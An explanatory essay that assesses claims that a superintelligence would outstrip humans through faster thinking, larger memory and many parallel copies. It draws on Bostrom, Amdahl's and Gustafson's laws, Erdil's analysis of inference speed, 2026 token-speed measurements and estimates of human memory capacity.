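# Speed, Memory and Parallel Reasoning as Advantages of a Superintelligence over Humans

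## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Some reasons for expecting one concern insight or creativity, while others are simpler. A machine might think faster than a person, know more, hold more in mind at once, run as many copies, and try far more possible answers in a given time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known list of these advantages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and arguments that AI could far surpass people within months often start from some version of it. AI systems in 2026 already have parts of these advantages, so parts of the claim can be checked.

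Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, from May 2026, describes how Firefox engineers used AI models to find security bugs in the browser. They ran many copies of a model on separate virtual machines and assigned each copy one file. They told each copy to assume that its file contained a bug, find it, and write a test that triggered it. One Firefox release fixed 271 bugs found by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, 180 of them rated high in severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, including those found by other methods, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

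Each advantage helps with a different part of this work. Stored knowledge helps with obscure faults, such as one that appeared only when the test imitated a malicious server in the internet's address-lookup system. Another fault, 15 years old, appeared only when unusual conditions coincided in distant parts of the browser, so finding it took enough working memory to consider those parts together. Speed shortens each round of reading, guessing and testing, while copies let the search cover many files at once. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that errors in handling memory are especially easy to confirm because a standard detection tool either raises an alarm or doesn't. Any procedure that accepts or rejects a possible answer in this way is a verifier.

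Mozilla did not measure how much each of these contributed, and it credits both better models and its own better tooling. People still did the fixing, with more than 100 contributing code over what the company describes as long days.

### Bostrom's three forms and the lists of advantages

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster, according to Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group across many general fields. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes the third form, quality superintelligence, as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual analogy is the difference between people and other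 animals, since a chimpanzee could not do algebra even with unlimited time.

*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares speed and collective superintelligence using the example of looking up a fact online. A person running at ten times normal speed finds the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. A collective needs work that can be divided, and communication among its members adds overhead, so the guide concludes that a comparable fast mind can do anything the collective can, at least as well. Groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could try varied approaches one after another.

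Bostrom also held that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. In his terms, the three forms differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach". A mind that is merely fast would have to do the research that yields a better mind before it could reach quality superintelligence, so the claim of equal indirect reach assumes that such research would succeed.

Bostrom's list of ten advantages, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, has five entries for hardware and five for software. The first is the speed of the basic elements, since neurons switch far more slowly than processors. Signals also travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres per second or less, while optical links carry them at the speed of light. This limits a brain's size. If a signal must cross the system and return within 10 milliseconds, a brain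 can occupy no more than about a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet. On memory, Bostrom wrote that human working memory holds four or five "chunks", and cited an estimate that an adult brain stores about one billion bits. He warned against comparing working memory directly with a computer's RAM. The software entries most relevant to parallel reasoning are duplication and memory sharing. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that synchronize their databases periodically, so that every copy has what any of them learned in the past hour.

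Two years earlier, Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorted similar material into four groups: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and human handicaps such as biased reasoning. He counted as an advantage anything that lets digital minds gain more general ability to achieve goals than humans have. He argued that even small differences in speed add up, since a mind 10% faster gains more than an extra month of thinking each year.

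| Kind of advantage | Entries in Bostrom's list | Entries in Sotala's list | Part of the speed, memory and parallelism claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Speed of elements, internal communication | Serial power | Yes |
| More knowledge, more in mind at once | Storage capacity, number of elements | Parallel power, memory | Yes |
| Many copies | Duplication, memory sharing | Copying, communication, transfer of skills | Yes |
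| Unity of purpose | Goal coordination | Perfect co-operation | Only where it affects how copies divide work |
| Redesigning one's own mind | Editability, new modules | Better algorithms, new modules, changed motivation | No |
| Freedom from human failings | Reliability, lifespan | Absence of bias | No |

Neither list has a separate entry for testing many candidate answers. That ability comes from combining speed and copies with a verifier that uses little compute. The claim excludes motivation and self-modification because a mind can be fast and have a large memory without wanting anything or being able to rebuild itself. It still covers AI systems that do AI research, since they can work on the next system, as human engineers do, without being able to modify themselves.

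### How a language model produces an answer

The AI systems at issue today are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a very large network of calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the network predicts the next piece of text well. They then stay fixed and hold what the model has learned.

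The pieces of text are called tokens. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. To write, the computer runs one pass through the network, which gives a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and runs another pass with the new token included. A 300-word answer therefore needs about 400 passes, and with this basic procedure each pass can start only after the previous one finishes.

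Each pass can draw on the model's parameters and on the text available to it, which includes the user's request, any accompanying documents, and whatever the model has written so far. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls this a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. Anthropic's current leading models accept up to a million tokens, which its *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Every copy of a model uses the same parameters but has its own context, so what one copy reads during a job does not reach the others unless somebody arranges for it.

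Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, often hundreds or thousands of tokens that the user may never see. This reasoning takes time and uses up space in the context window. It has also become a main way to get better results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from further training after the initial phase and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

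### Four quantities that people confuse

Generation speed is the number of tokens per second that one copy writes. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the 2026 release of Claude Opus 5, gives that model's speed as 52.8 tokens per second, or about 40 words. Throughput is the total across all copies on given hardware. If a hundred copies each write 50 tokens per second, throughput is 5,000 tokens per second, but no individual copy reasons any faster.

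Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, shows why the two come apart. For each new token the chip has to fetch the parameters from its memory, which for a model of 70 billion parameters at two bytes each means moving 140 gigabytes. In the simplest case, one chip and short texts, the time per token is

max( *pN*/*B* , 2*Nb*/*C* )

where *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the rate at which the chip reads memory, *b* the number of requests it handles together, and *C* its arithmetic operations per second. The first term is the time for fetching and the second the time for calculating. One fetch can serve many requests. Up to a batch of *b* = *pC*/2*B*, then, additional users raise throughput and nobody waits longer; beyond that point everyone slows down. A provider can speed up a single copy by spreading it over more chips, but the chips then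 lose time exchanging results. Erdil derives a number of chips past which adding more makes generation slower, even for a buyer to whom cost is no object.

Memory capacity includes both the knowledge stored in a model's parameters and the amount of text its context window can hold. The size of either doesn't measure how much the model can use well. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the context window fills.

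Quality of thought is how good the resulting reasoning is. Anthropic's *Fast mode* illustrates how it differs from speed. It offers the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual generation speed, at a premium price, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". This is the vendor's claim, but it is plausible because the parameters are the same. Anthropic has a separate setting for how much a model reasons before answering. When time is limited, however, speed can affect quality. A copy that writes 2.5 times faster can fit 2.5 times as much reasoning into an hour, and on some problems the extra reasoning produces a better answer, though how much speed improves quality has to be measured.

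### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Some work is serial, meaning that each step must wait for an earlier one. Other work is parallel, and many workers can do it at the same time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how severely the serial part limits the whole. If a share *f* of a job can be split over *n* workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

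If 90% of a job can be split among workers, a thousand workers finish it 9.9 times faster than one. No number of workers can make it more than 10 times faster, because the remaining 10% takes just as long. If 99% can be split, a thousand workers finish it 91 times faster. The same arithmetic applies to a single fast mind. If thinking takes up 90% of a project and waiting for tests or deliveries takes up the rest, a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the project 9.9 times faster.

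Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied that people usually use a bigger machine to take on a bigger job rather than to do the same one. At Sandia National Laboratories, his group ran three physical simulations on 1,024 processors, with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula would allow speed-ups of about 110 to 200. Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021, because the simulations grew with the machine and nearly all the growth was in the parallel part. His formula holds running time constant. If *s* is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, the speed-up on *N* processors is *N* + (1 − *N*)*s*, so a serial share of 10 percent and 1,000 processors give a speed-up of about 900.

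The figures 9.9 and 900 are compatible. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that they use different definitions of the serial share, which Amdahl measured on one processor and Gustafson on many. A job that spends nine tenths of its time on parallel work when run on 1,000 processors would be 99.99% parallel on a single processor, and Amdahl's formula then gives 900 as well. In the Firefox case, a thousand more copies do little to shorten the path from one suspicious line of code to a finished repair, but they let Mozilla search a thousand more files in the same week. Much of the dispute over large numbers of AI workers is about which of these counts as progress, and that depends on the goal.

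### The argument

A capability gap is the difference in what two agents can achieve, not in their speed or memory. If one program reads code fifty times faster than another but both have found the same faults by the end of the week, there is no capability gap on that task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff here lasts months or less, though Bostrom used the term only for takeoffs lasting minutes to days.

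The argument then runs in four steps:

1. Machines have, or will have, large advantages over people in speed, memory, copying and the rapid checking of answers.
2. These advantages raise what machines can achieve.
3. AI research is among the things they get better at, so better systems arrive sooner and bring greater advantages with them.
4. The capability gap between machines and people therefore opens quickly.

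The first step can largely be tested by measurement, at least for present systems. The second requires turning a measured advantage into an achievement, which serial work, poor recall or the lack of a good verifier can each prevent or limit. The third allows for feedback, most purely in a "speed explosion", where faster researchers build ever faster computers. Even if all three hold, the fourth also requires that improvements not become harder faster than the researchers become better. Sotala took a sudden takeoff seriously, but called the extent to which digital minds could realize their advantages "an open question" and thought that a development over years or decades could also be dangerous.

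Human science offers a rough precedent for the second and third steps, since the number of scientists has grown enormously. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter named PhilGoetz claimed, based on four lists of significant advances, that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists rose. He blamed poor organization, saying that researchers cannot absorb most of what others publish. Others answered that earlier generations had taken the easy discoveries, and a physicist who worked on graphene described how each publishable experiment in that field had been harder than the last. The physicist also doubted that a scientific community cut back to its size in the 1700s could keep up today's pace, as PhilGoetz's view seemed to imply. The figures are one commenter's unpublished counts, and we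 cannot use them to tell which explanation is right. The answer matters for machines, because copies that share what they learn might avoid the organizational problem but would be slowed, as people are, by a shortage of easy discoveries.

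## How fast AI systems think compared with people

The fastest large language models of 2026 write about a hundred times faster than a person's inner speech. People who compare the clock speed of a processor with the firing rate of a neuron get a much larger figure, and conclude that a machine could think millions of times faster than a person. The two figures differ so widely because a processor needs a great many clock cycles to produce one word of an answer.

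### The argument from components

Bostrom gave the figures that most people quote. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor's clock ticks about two billion times a second (2 gigahertz), which is ten million times faster. The processor can start a new elementary operation at each tick. If a thought consists of elementary operations, and a machine needs about as many of them in sequence as a brain does, the machine could have the same thought in a ten-millionth of the time.

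Evidence from the brain gives some support to the premise about sequence. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond, so anything a person does within one second can involve little more than a hundred sequential steps, and Bostrom thought the true number might be a few dozen. People can recognise a face or understand a short sentence in that time, so the brain must do these things with a very large number of neurons working in parallel through a short sequence of steps. A machine with enough parallel hardware would also need only a short sequence to do them.

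But each of those hundred steps involves a vast number of neurons, while one tick of a processor's clock completes only a tiny part of such a step. Firing rates and clock rates measure only the smallest events in each system, so to compare how fast people and machines think, we need to know how long the machine takes to complete a whole step.

### Erdil's objection and the replies to it

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) worked out how fast the language models of the time think. Most of them run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. A GPU's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, which is too short for any useful piece of a model's work. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. A model's main operation is matrix multiplication, which combines a large table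 of parameters with the numbers that represent the text. An A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to use the chip efficiently.

Many of these multiplications have to happen in order. A typical large model had about 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in each layer that needed the previous result. One pass through the network therefore took

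100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds

which allows 50 tokens per second. At the A100's top clock rate, 20 milliseconds contains about 28 million ticks. A neuron at its top rate fires four times in the same period. On this calculation the tenmillionfold advantage in components has bought almost nothing in the time per step.

Erdil also compared computing power. He assumed the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip can do, although the brain uses 20 watts and the chip 700. Generating one token with a leading model took 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, so hardware matching the brain's computing power could have run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concluded that current models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though they could do far more in parallel.

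One commenter had never heard anyone make the clock-speed argument, but another participant recalled Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, making it in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. As the participant remembered it, Yudkowsky argued that processors were already fast enough and lacked only the brain's algorithm.

In several replies, commenters accept Erdil's main point but dispute what follows from it. One commenter observed that the complaint applies equally to neurons, since a single firing doesn't complete any useful thinking either. The same commenter thought that clock rate still indicates how much room the hardware has to run faster. A desktop processor gives off around 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01, so if somebody worked out what computation the brain performs, a machine could run it at a far higher power density and probably much faster.

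An engineer who works on chips for running AI models argued that if every connection in a model of 175 billion parameters had its own multiplying circuit, signals could pass through the layers at close to clock speed, perhaps a million times faster than in a brain. By the engineer's count, this would take about 310,000 times the circuitry of an H100 chip. Erdil considered a larger version with 10¹⁵ circuits and replied that it would cover about two square kilometres, so the speed of light would limit a shared clock to around 300 kilohertz. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of separate chips with optical links and no shared clock, but expected nobody to build such a machine because the same silicon earns more when many users share it.

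Other commenters preferred to compare output. At 50 tokens per second, a model writes about 18,000 lines of code in an hour, which one commenter estimated to be 100 times what an average programmer manages. Erdil objected that this ignores quality. GPT-4 took longer per token than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any hard task. He added that, by the commenters' reasoning, a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. The most useful reply proposed comparing times only on problems that both parties can solve, since a system that can't solve a problem is neither faster nor slower at it. That commenter judged language models to be 10 to 100 times faster than people on such problems.

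Erdil and one commenter also disagreed about which kind of speed matters. Erdil preferred to add up all the arithmetic that AI systems do and compare it with the roughly 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second of eight billion brains. The commenter replied that total output doesn't straightforwardly speed up history, whereas a mind that runs 10 to 100 times faster in sequence gets through decades of thinking in a year. Sequential speed is central to any job with a long series of steps that must be done in order, so the speed of a single copy is worth measuring even if the total turns out to matter more.

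Erdil presented 20 milliseconds per token as a minimum, but by mid-2026 companies were running models of about a trillion parameters at one millisecond per token. His estimate was too high because it allowed 100 microseconds for each multiplication, which assumes that the provider wants to keep the chip fully occupied. With the 4.5-microsecond minimum from the same post, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens per second. The best GPU results have since come close to that speed, though partly by other means.

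The objection still holds in principle, because nobody could have derived the speed of AI systems from the ratio between a processor's clock rate and a neuron's firing rate. Generation speeds rose about twentyfold in two and a half years, from 50 tokens per second in 2024 to 1,000 in 2026. Clock rates explain very little of that increase, since Nvidia's leading chips ran at about 1.5 gigahertz in 2016 and 1.7 in 2022.

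### How fast people think

One measure of how fast people think is the speed of their inner speech. The psychologist R. J. Korba estimated it at about 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens per second at three quarters of a word per token. But inner speech is heavily abbreviated, and the same thoughts spelled out in full sentences would come to about 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens per second. Language models mostly write full sentences, so either figure is defensible, and the choice changes every comparison by a factor of eleven.

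Using a different measure, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated the speed of human thought at about 10 bits per second in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, and Meister told The Transmitter that the measure is the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. They reviewed existing studies of human performance (Caltech Magazine, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*) and ran no new experiments.

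"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" estimates the information rate of each human activity from how many different outcomes a person could have produced in the time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. In typing, for example, how hard the typist strikes a key doesn't count, because the text comes out the same. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

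Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving helps test whether slow hand movements explain the low rates at which people process information, because competitors study the cube before solving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements. One record holder memorised the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, with little use of the hands, at a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Another champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. Across the tasks compared, rates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a rough order of magnitude.

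Together, the brain's components transmit information much faster than this. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Even a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits around 10, as much as the whole person by this measure. Component speeds are therefore a poor guide to the speed of thought in people too.

The main objection is that Zheng and Meister measure behaviour rather than processing inside the brain. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the *New York Times* (Zimmer, 2024) that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including these would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He accepted the figure for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, an article on brain–computer interfaces, attributes the 10 bits per second to the slow,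 high-level choices in a task. A cube solver chooses the next turn only a few times a second, while trained movements, touch and the mechanics of the cube handle the rest. Jiang considers it an open empirical question whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs behind those choices.

The same difficulty arises with a machine. Suppose a model writes 750 tokens per second, at four characters per token and one bit per character. That is 3,000 bits per second, or 300 times the typist's rate. But if the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then answers yes or no, it has made one binary choice in 13 seconds. A person who thinks for an hour and then says yes scores far lower, yet we wouldn't conclude that the person had hardly been thinking. The measure suits typing and cube-solving better than deliberation. Inner speech is more like a model's written reasoning, so it is a better basis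 for comparison here, even with its elevenfold uncertainty.

### Generation speeds in 2026

In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote about 8 tokens per second, which matches the lower estimate of inner speech. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced on 13 August that GPT-5.6 Sol could run at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. The fast version runs on chips made by Cerebras and is available only to selected customers. According to Cerebras (2026), it uses the same parameters, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard version, so the gain doesn't come from using a smaller model.

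Those are the vendors' figures. An outside firm, Artificial Analysis, measured 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also on Cerebras hardware. VentureBeat (2026) reported this result in May and added that the next-fastest provider, which used GPUs, was 6.7 times slower.

That lead did not last long. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reported in June that Xiaomi, working with the inference company TileRT, had passed 1,000 tokens per second with another trillion-parameter model on an ordinary eight-GPU server. Dr. Web's *1000 Tokens/s* reports that the demonstration peaked at about 1,200. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) describes a November test in which one agent received 848 tokens per second from a rack of Nvidia chips, up from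 596 on the same rack about a month earlier.

Small models can run much faster. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) describes a chip from the Canadian start-up Taalas that implements a single model directly in hardware. The model dates from July 2024 and has 8 billion parameters, which Taalas stores at low precision, using three or six bits each.

| Model | Tokens per second, one copy | Multiple of inner speech (8.4 per second) | Multiple of inner speech spelled out (93 per second) | Reported by |
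|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 6 | 0.6 | OpenAI (implied) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 89 | 8 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 848 | 100 | 9 | EconoTimes |
| Kimi K2.6 | 981 | 116 | 11 | VentureBeat |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | over 1,000 | about 120 | 11 | Gizchina |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 17,000 | 2,000 | 180 | Willison |

The large models at their fastest are therefore between 8 and 120 times as fast as inner speech, and most of that range comes from uncertainty about how fast people think. On the higher estimate of human thinking speed, the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol is slower than a person.

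### From tokens to finished tasks

The size of a token depends on how engineers divide text, and a model with longer tokens could write more text at the same number of tokens per second. Models also differ in how many tokens they use on the same problem. In the basic procedure for generating text, a model does about as much calculation for an easily predicted word as for the decisive word in a proof. People think partly in images and imagined movements, which word counts leave out. A model that produces tokens 100 times as fast as a person therefore doesn't necessarily have 100 thoughts in the time the person has one.

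A chess program can examine positions far faster than any person and still take longer to find an equally good move. Erdil pointed out in the discussion of his post that a program on a home computer in 1997 could match the best human players only if it had orders of magnitude more time to think than they did. Another participant replied that the human players would also have improved with the extra time, perhaps by more than the program. Both points are reasons to measure speed by timing whole tasks at a fixed standard of quality.

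For whole tasks, the gain is smaller than the gain in tokens per second. An agent, meaning a model that works through a job in many steps and uses tools on the way, has to wait for web pages to load, programs to run and people to reply. Suppose it spends half its time generating text and half waiting. By Amdahl's law, a 14-fold speed-up in generation makes the whole job faster by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/14) = 1.9

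and an infinitely fast model would only double the speed.

Cerebras has published figures for whole tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. On a sample from GDPval, a set of professional assignments in fields such as law, finance and engineering, the fast version finished 5.6 times faster than the standard one at matched quality. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic knowledge, it finished successful work 6.9 times faster. If generation was 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law implies that it took up about 88% of the standard version's time on the professional assignments and 92% on the exam questions. Even with infinitely fast generation, the professional assignments would have gone only about nine times faster. The vendor chose these examples, so in ordinary work the share of time spent on anything other than generation may well be larger.

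Small delays add up when a job has many steps. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) attributes the new commercial interest in speed to agents, which plan, act, check and correct, and must wait for each call to the model to finish before making the next. Each wait also depends on more than the length of the visible answer. In the Kimi test that VentureBeat reports, a coding request of 10,000 tokens with a 500-token answer took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras hardware and 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service. At 981 tokens per second, the answer accounts for only half a second. Reading the request and reasoning about it took most of the rest.

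OpenAI's researchers have benefited from the fast mode in their own work. They had commonly started a batch of experiments in the evening and looked at the results in the morning, and OpenAI expects the fast mode to allow several rounds in a working day. That is possible only where the model was the slow part, because a faster model doesn't shorten an experiment that itself takes eight hours to run.

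### What limits the speed of one copy

For large models, fetching the parameters from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 has less to fetch because it uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, or 16 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so it would take nearly 5 milliseconds to read them, which allows about 200 tokens per second. The whole model takes up about 500 gigabytes and an H100 holds only 80, so a provider has to divide the model among several chips. This also makes reading faster if the chips all read their parts at the same time.

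The chips then have to combine their results. Erdil puts the fixed delay for one such exchange within a server of eight H100s at 30 microseconds, even for a single-byte message. With one exchange per layer and 100 layers, a model would lose 3 milliseconds per token. That delay alone would limit it to about 330 tokens per second, however fast the memory was. Erdil calculates that the capacity of the connections between chips, which people often blame, dominates only for messages above about 10 megabytes. Messages that large would require a chip to handle 500 or more requests together, which nobody who wants fast answers would do.

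He derives two rough rules from this analysis. Generation speed falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Generation speed also rises with the cube root of memory speed, so memory must be eight times as fast to double it.

Cerebras avoids part of the problem by making one chip out of an entire silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. Each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory beside its 900,000 processing cores and reads it at 21 petabytes per second, some 6,400 times as fast as an H100. Erdil's cube-root rule would predict an 18- to 19-fold gain in generation speed, and the actual gain for GPT-5.6 Sol was 14-fold. The rule describes GPUs, so the closeness may be partly luck, but it fits the general picture that a very large increase in memory speed produces a moderate increase in generation speed. A large model still needs many wafers.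 Kimi K2.6, for example, needs about 20 systems. Cerebras puts consecutive complete layers on each wafer, so only intermediate results have to move between wafers.

Software can also make models much faster. In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The model can then produce several tokens with one fetch of its parameters and one set of delays. Erdil finds that this can double the speed at no extra cost and with no loss of quality. According to Dr. Web, Xiaomi combined a technique for predicting several tokens per pass, four-bit parameters, and software that removes the short pauses between operations. Such pauses are part of the 4.5 microseconds in Erdil's earlier calculation.

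### Exchanging copies for speed

A provider with a fixed stock of chips can choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. In the ideal case, it can replace *k*³ copies with one that runs *k*² times faster, which divides total throughput by *k*. With *k* = 5, it would replace 125 copies writing 50 tokens per second each with one copy writing 1,250. Total output would drop from 6,250 tokens per second to 1,250.

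Because of the way chips share a multiplication, making copies of a model run *k*² times faster means running 1/*k*³ as many. Suppose that *k*² groups of chips each run a batch of copies. The provider merges the groups, so that all the chips work on every pass and each holds a block of the parameters 1/*k*² the size. Reading the parameters then takes 1/*k*² of the time. The chips also exchange intermediate results, but the amount each chip exchanges per copy shrinks only by a factor of *k*, because it depends on the length of the block's side and not on its area. To keep these exchanges from slowing down the passes, the provider has to make the merged batch *k* times smaller than each original batch. This one batch replaces *k*² batches, so the number of copies falls by a factor of *k*³.

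Whether many slow copies or one fast copy is better depends on the work. If 125 files need searching, 125 slow copies finish five times sooner than the fast one. But when each step of an argument depends on the last, extra copies don't help, and the fast copy finishes 25 times sooner. This exchange of copies for speed matters more as computing power grows. Erdil credits the idea to the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who estimated that by 2030 a developer could have the means to run over a million copies at human speed.

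Erdil notes that without fixed delays, a provider could keep quadrupling the speed indefinitely by doubling the cost per token each time. The delays limit the speed. At 1,250 tokens per second, a pass takes 0.8 milliseconds, which gives a model with 100 layers 8 microseconds per layer. One exchange between H100s takes 30 microseconds, so the example with 125 copies is impossible on that hardware unless a provider shortens the exchanges or generates several tokens per pass.

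Current prices are consistent with the ideal exchange at a modest scale. Dr. Web reports that Xiaomi charges three times its normal price for about ten times the speed, and the formula with *k* = 3 gives nine times the speed at three times the cost. However, price isn't the same as cost, and Xiaomi also made the model's parameters smaller.

### How much faster hardware could become

There is little reason to think that human speed is near the limit for any thinking system. Jiang discusses evidence that mammalian brains kept much the same rhythms while their volume grew several thousandfold. Jiang also discusses a suggestion by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki that muscles may have set the pace, since commands have to reach them within a certain time. If that is right, people think at the speed they do partly because they have bodies to move, a constraint that computers don't have.

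The Taalas chip is the best evidence of what specialised hardware can do. It produces text about 2,000 times faster than inner speech, but with a model less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K2.6. Switching to a better model also requires a new chip, and the model Taalas chose was a year and a half old when the product was released.

Gwern's essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a demonstration in which Cerebras ran a 70-billion-parameter model at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a task in about 1.5 seconds. It lists ten ways to reduce that time. Some use fewer tokens, such as terser programming languages and compressed reasoning. Others make the model smaller or shallower, build its parameters into the circuits as Taalas does, or run the hardware at higher clock rates with stronger cooling. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if all of them together cut the time to 10 milliseconds,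 though he doubts anyone would need programs that quickly. His figure is a guess about how the separate gains would multiply. Nobody has combined them, and several would probably make the answers worse.

Estimates of a millionfold speed-up are even more speculative. One commenter on Erdil's 2024 post defended the possibility by pointing out that very few steps in a matrix multiplication must happen in sequence. With enough circuits, a machine can do all the multiplications at once and then add the products in pairs. This takes about 15 steps for a row of 10,000 numbers, so 200 matrix multiplications in sequence take about 3,000 steps. At one step per tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, a pass through the model would last 1.5 microseconds, and the model would write about 670,000 tokens per second, roughly 80,000 times the speed of inner speech.

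Even though that calculation ignores heat, the rest of the model's work and the distance between circuits, its result is still more than a hundred times smaller than the ten million from the component argument. It also assumes a model with today's depth that writes one token per pass. A shallower model, or one that needed fewer tokens to reach a conclusion, would think faster on the same circuits, but no one yet knows how far designers could reduce depth or token count before the thinking got worse.

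## How much AI systems know and how reliably they recall it

The largest language models store far more facts than a person remembers, but they can't always recall a fact they have stored, and many give a wrong answer when they should decline. So far there is little evidence that their broad knowledge leads to discoveries by itself.

### How much a person remembers

Bostrom's figure of one billion bits for human memory comes from Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) explains the main method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes to days later. Many tests were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory counted. To allow for lucky guesses, he compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He then divided the information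 people retained by the time they spent taking it in. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

At two bits per second, a person would store three billion bits over seventy years of waking life (about 1.5 billion seconds), before any later forgetting. Landauer also used other methods, some based on rates of loss from long-term memory, and his estimates centred on one billion bits. Merkle thought this figure accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it excludes skills such as riding a bicycle. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, independently estimated that an average adult stores 12.5 million bits about how English works, well within Landauer's total. Most of those bits are for the meanings of words.

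Estimates based on synapses, the connections between neurons, are much higher. *Artificial Stupidity* assumes one bit for each of about 10¹⁴ synapses, which gives 100,000 times Landauer's figure. The assumption is crude, since some synapses may store several bits. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for a better value by comparing pairs of synapses where one nerve fibre connects twice to the same branch of another neuron. The two synapses share a history, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely a synapse stores information.

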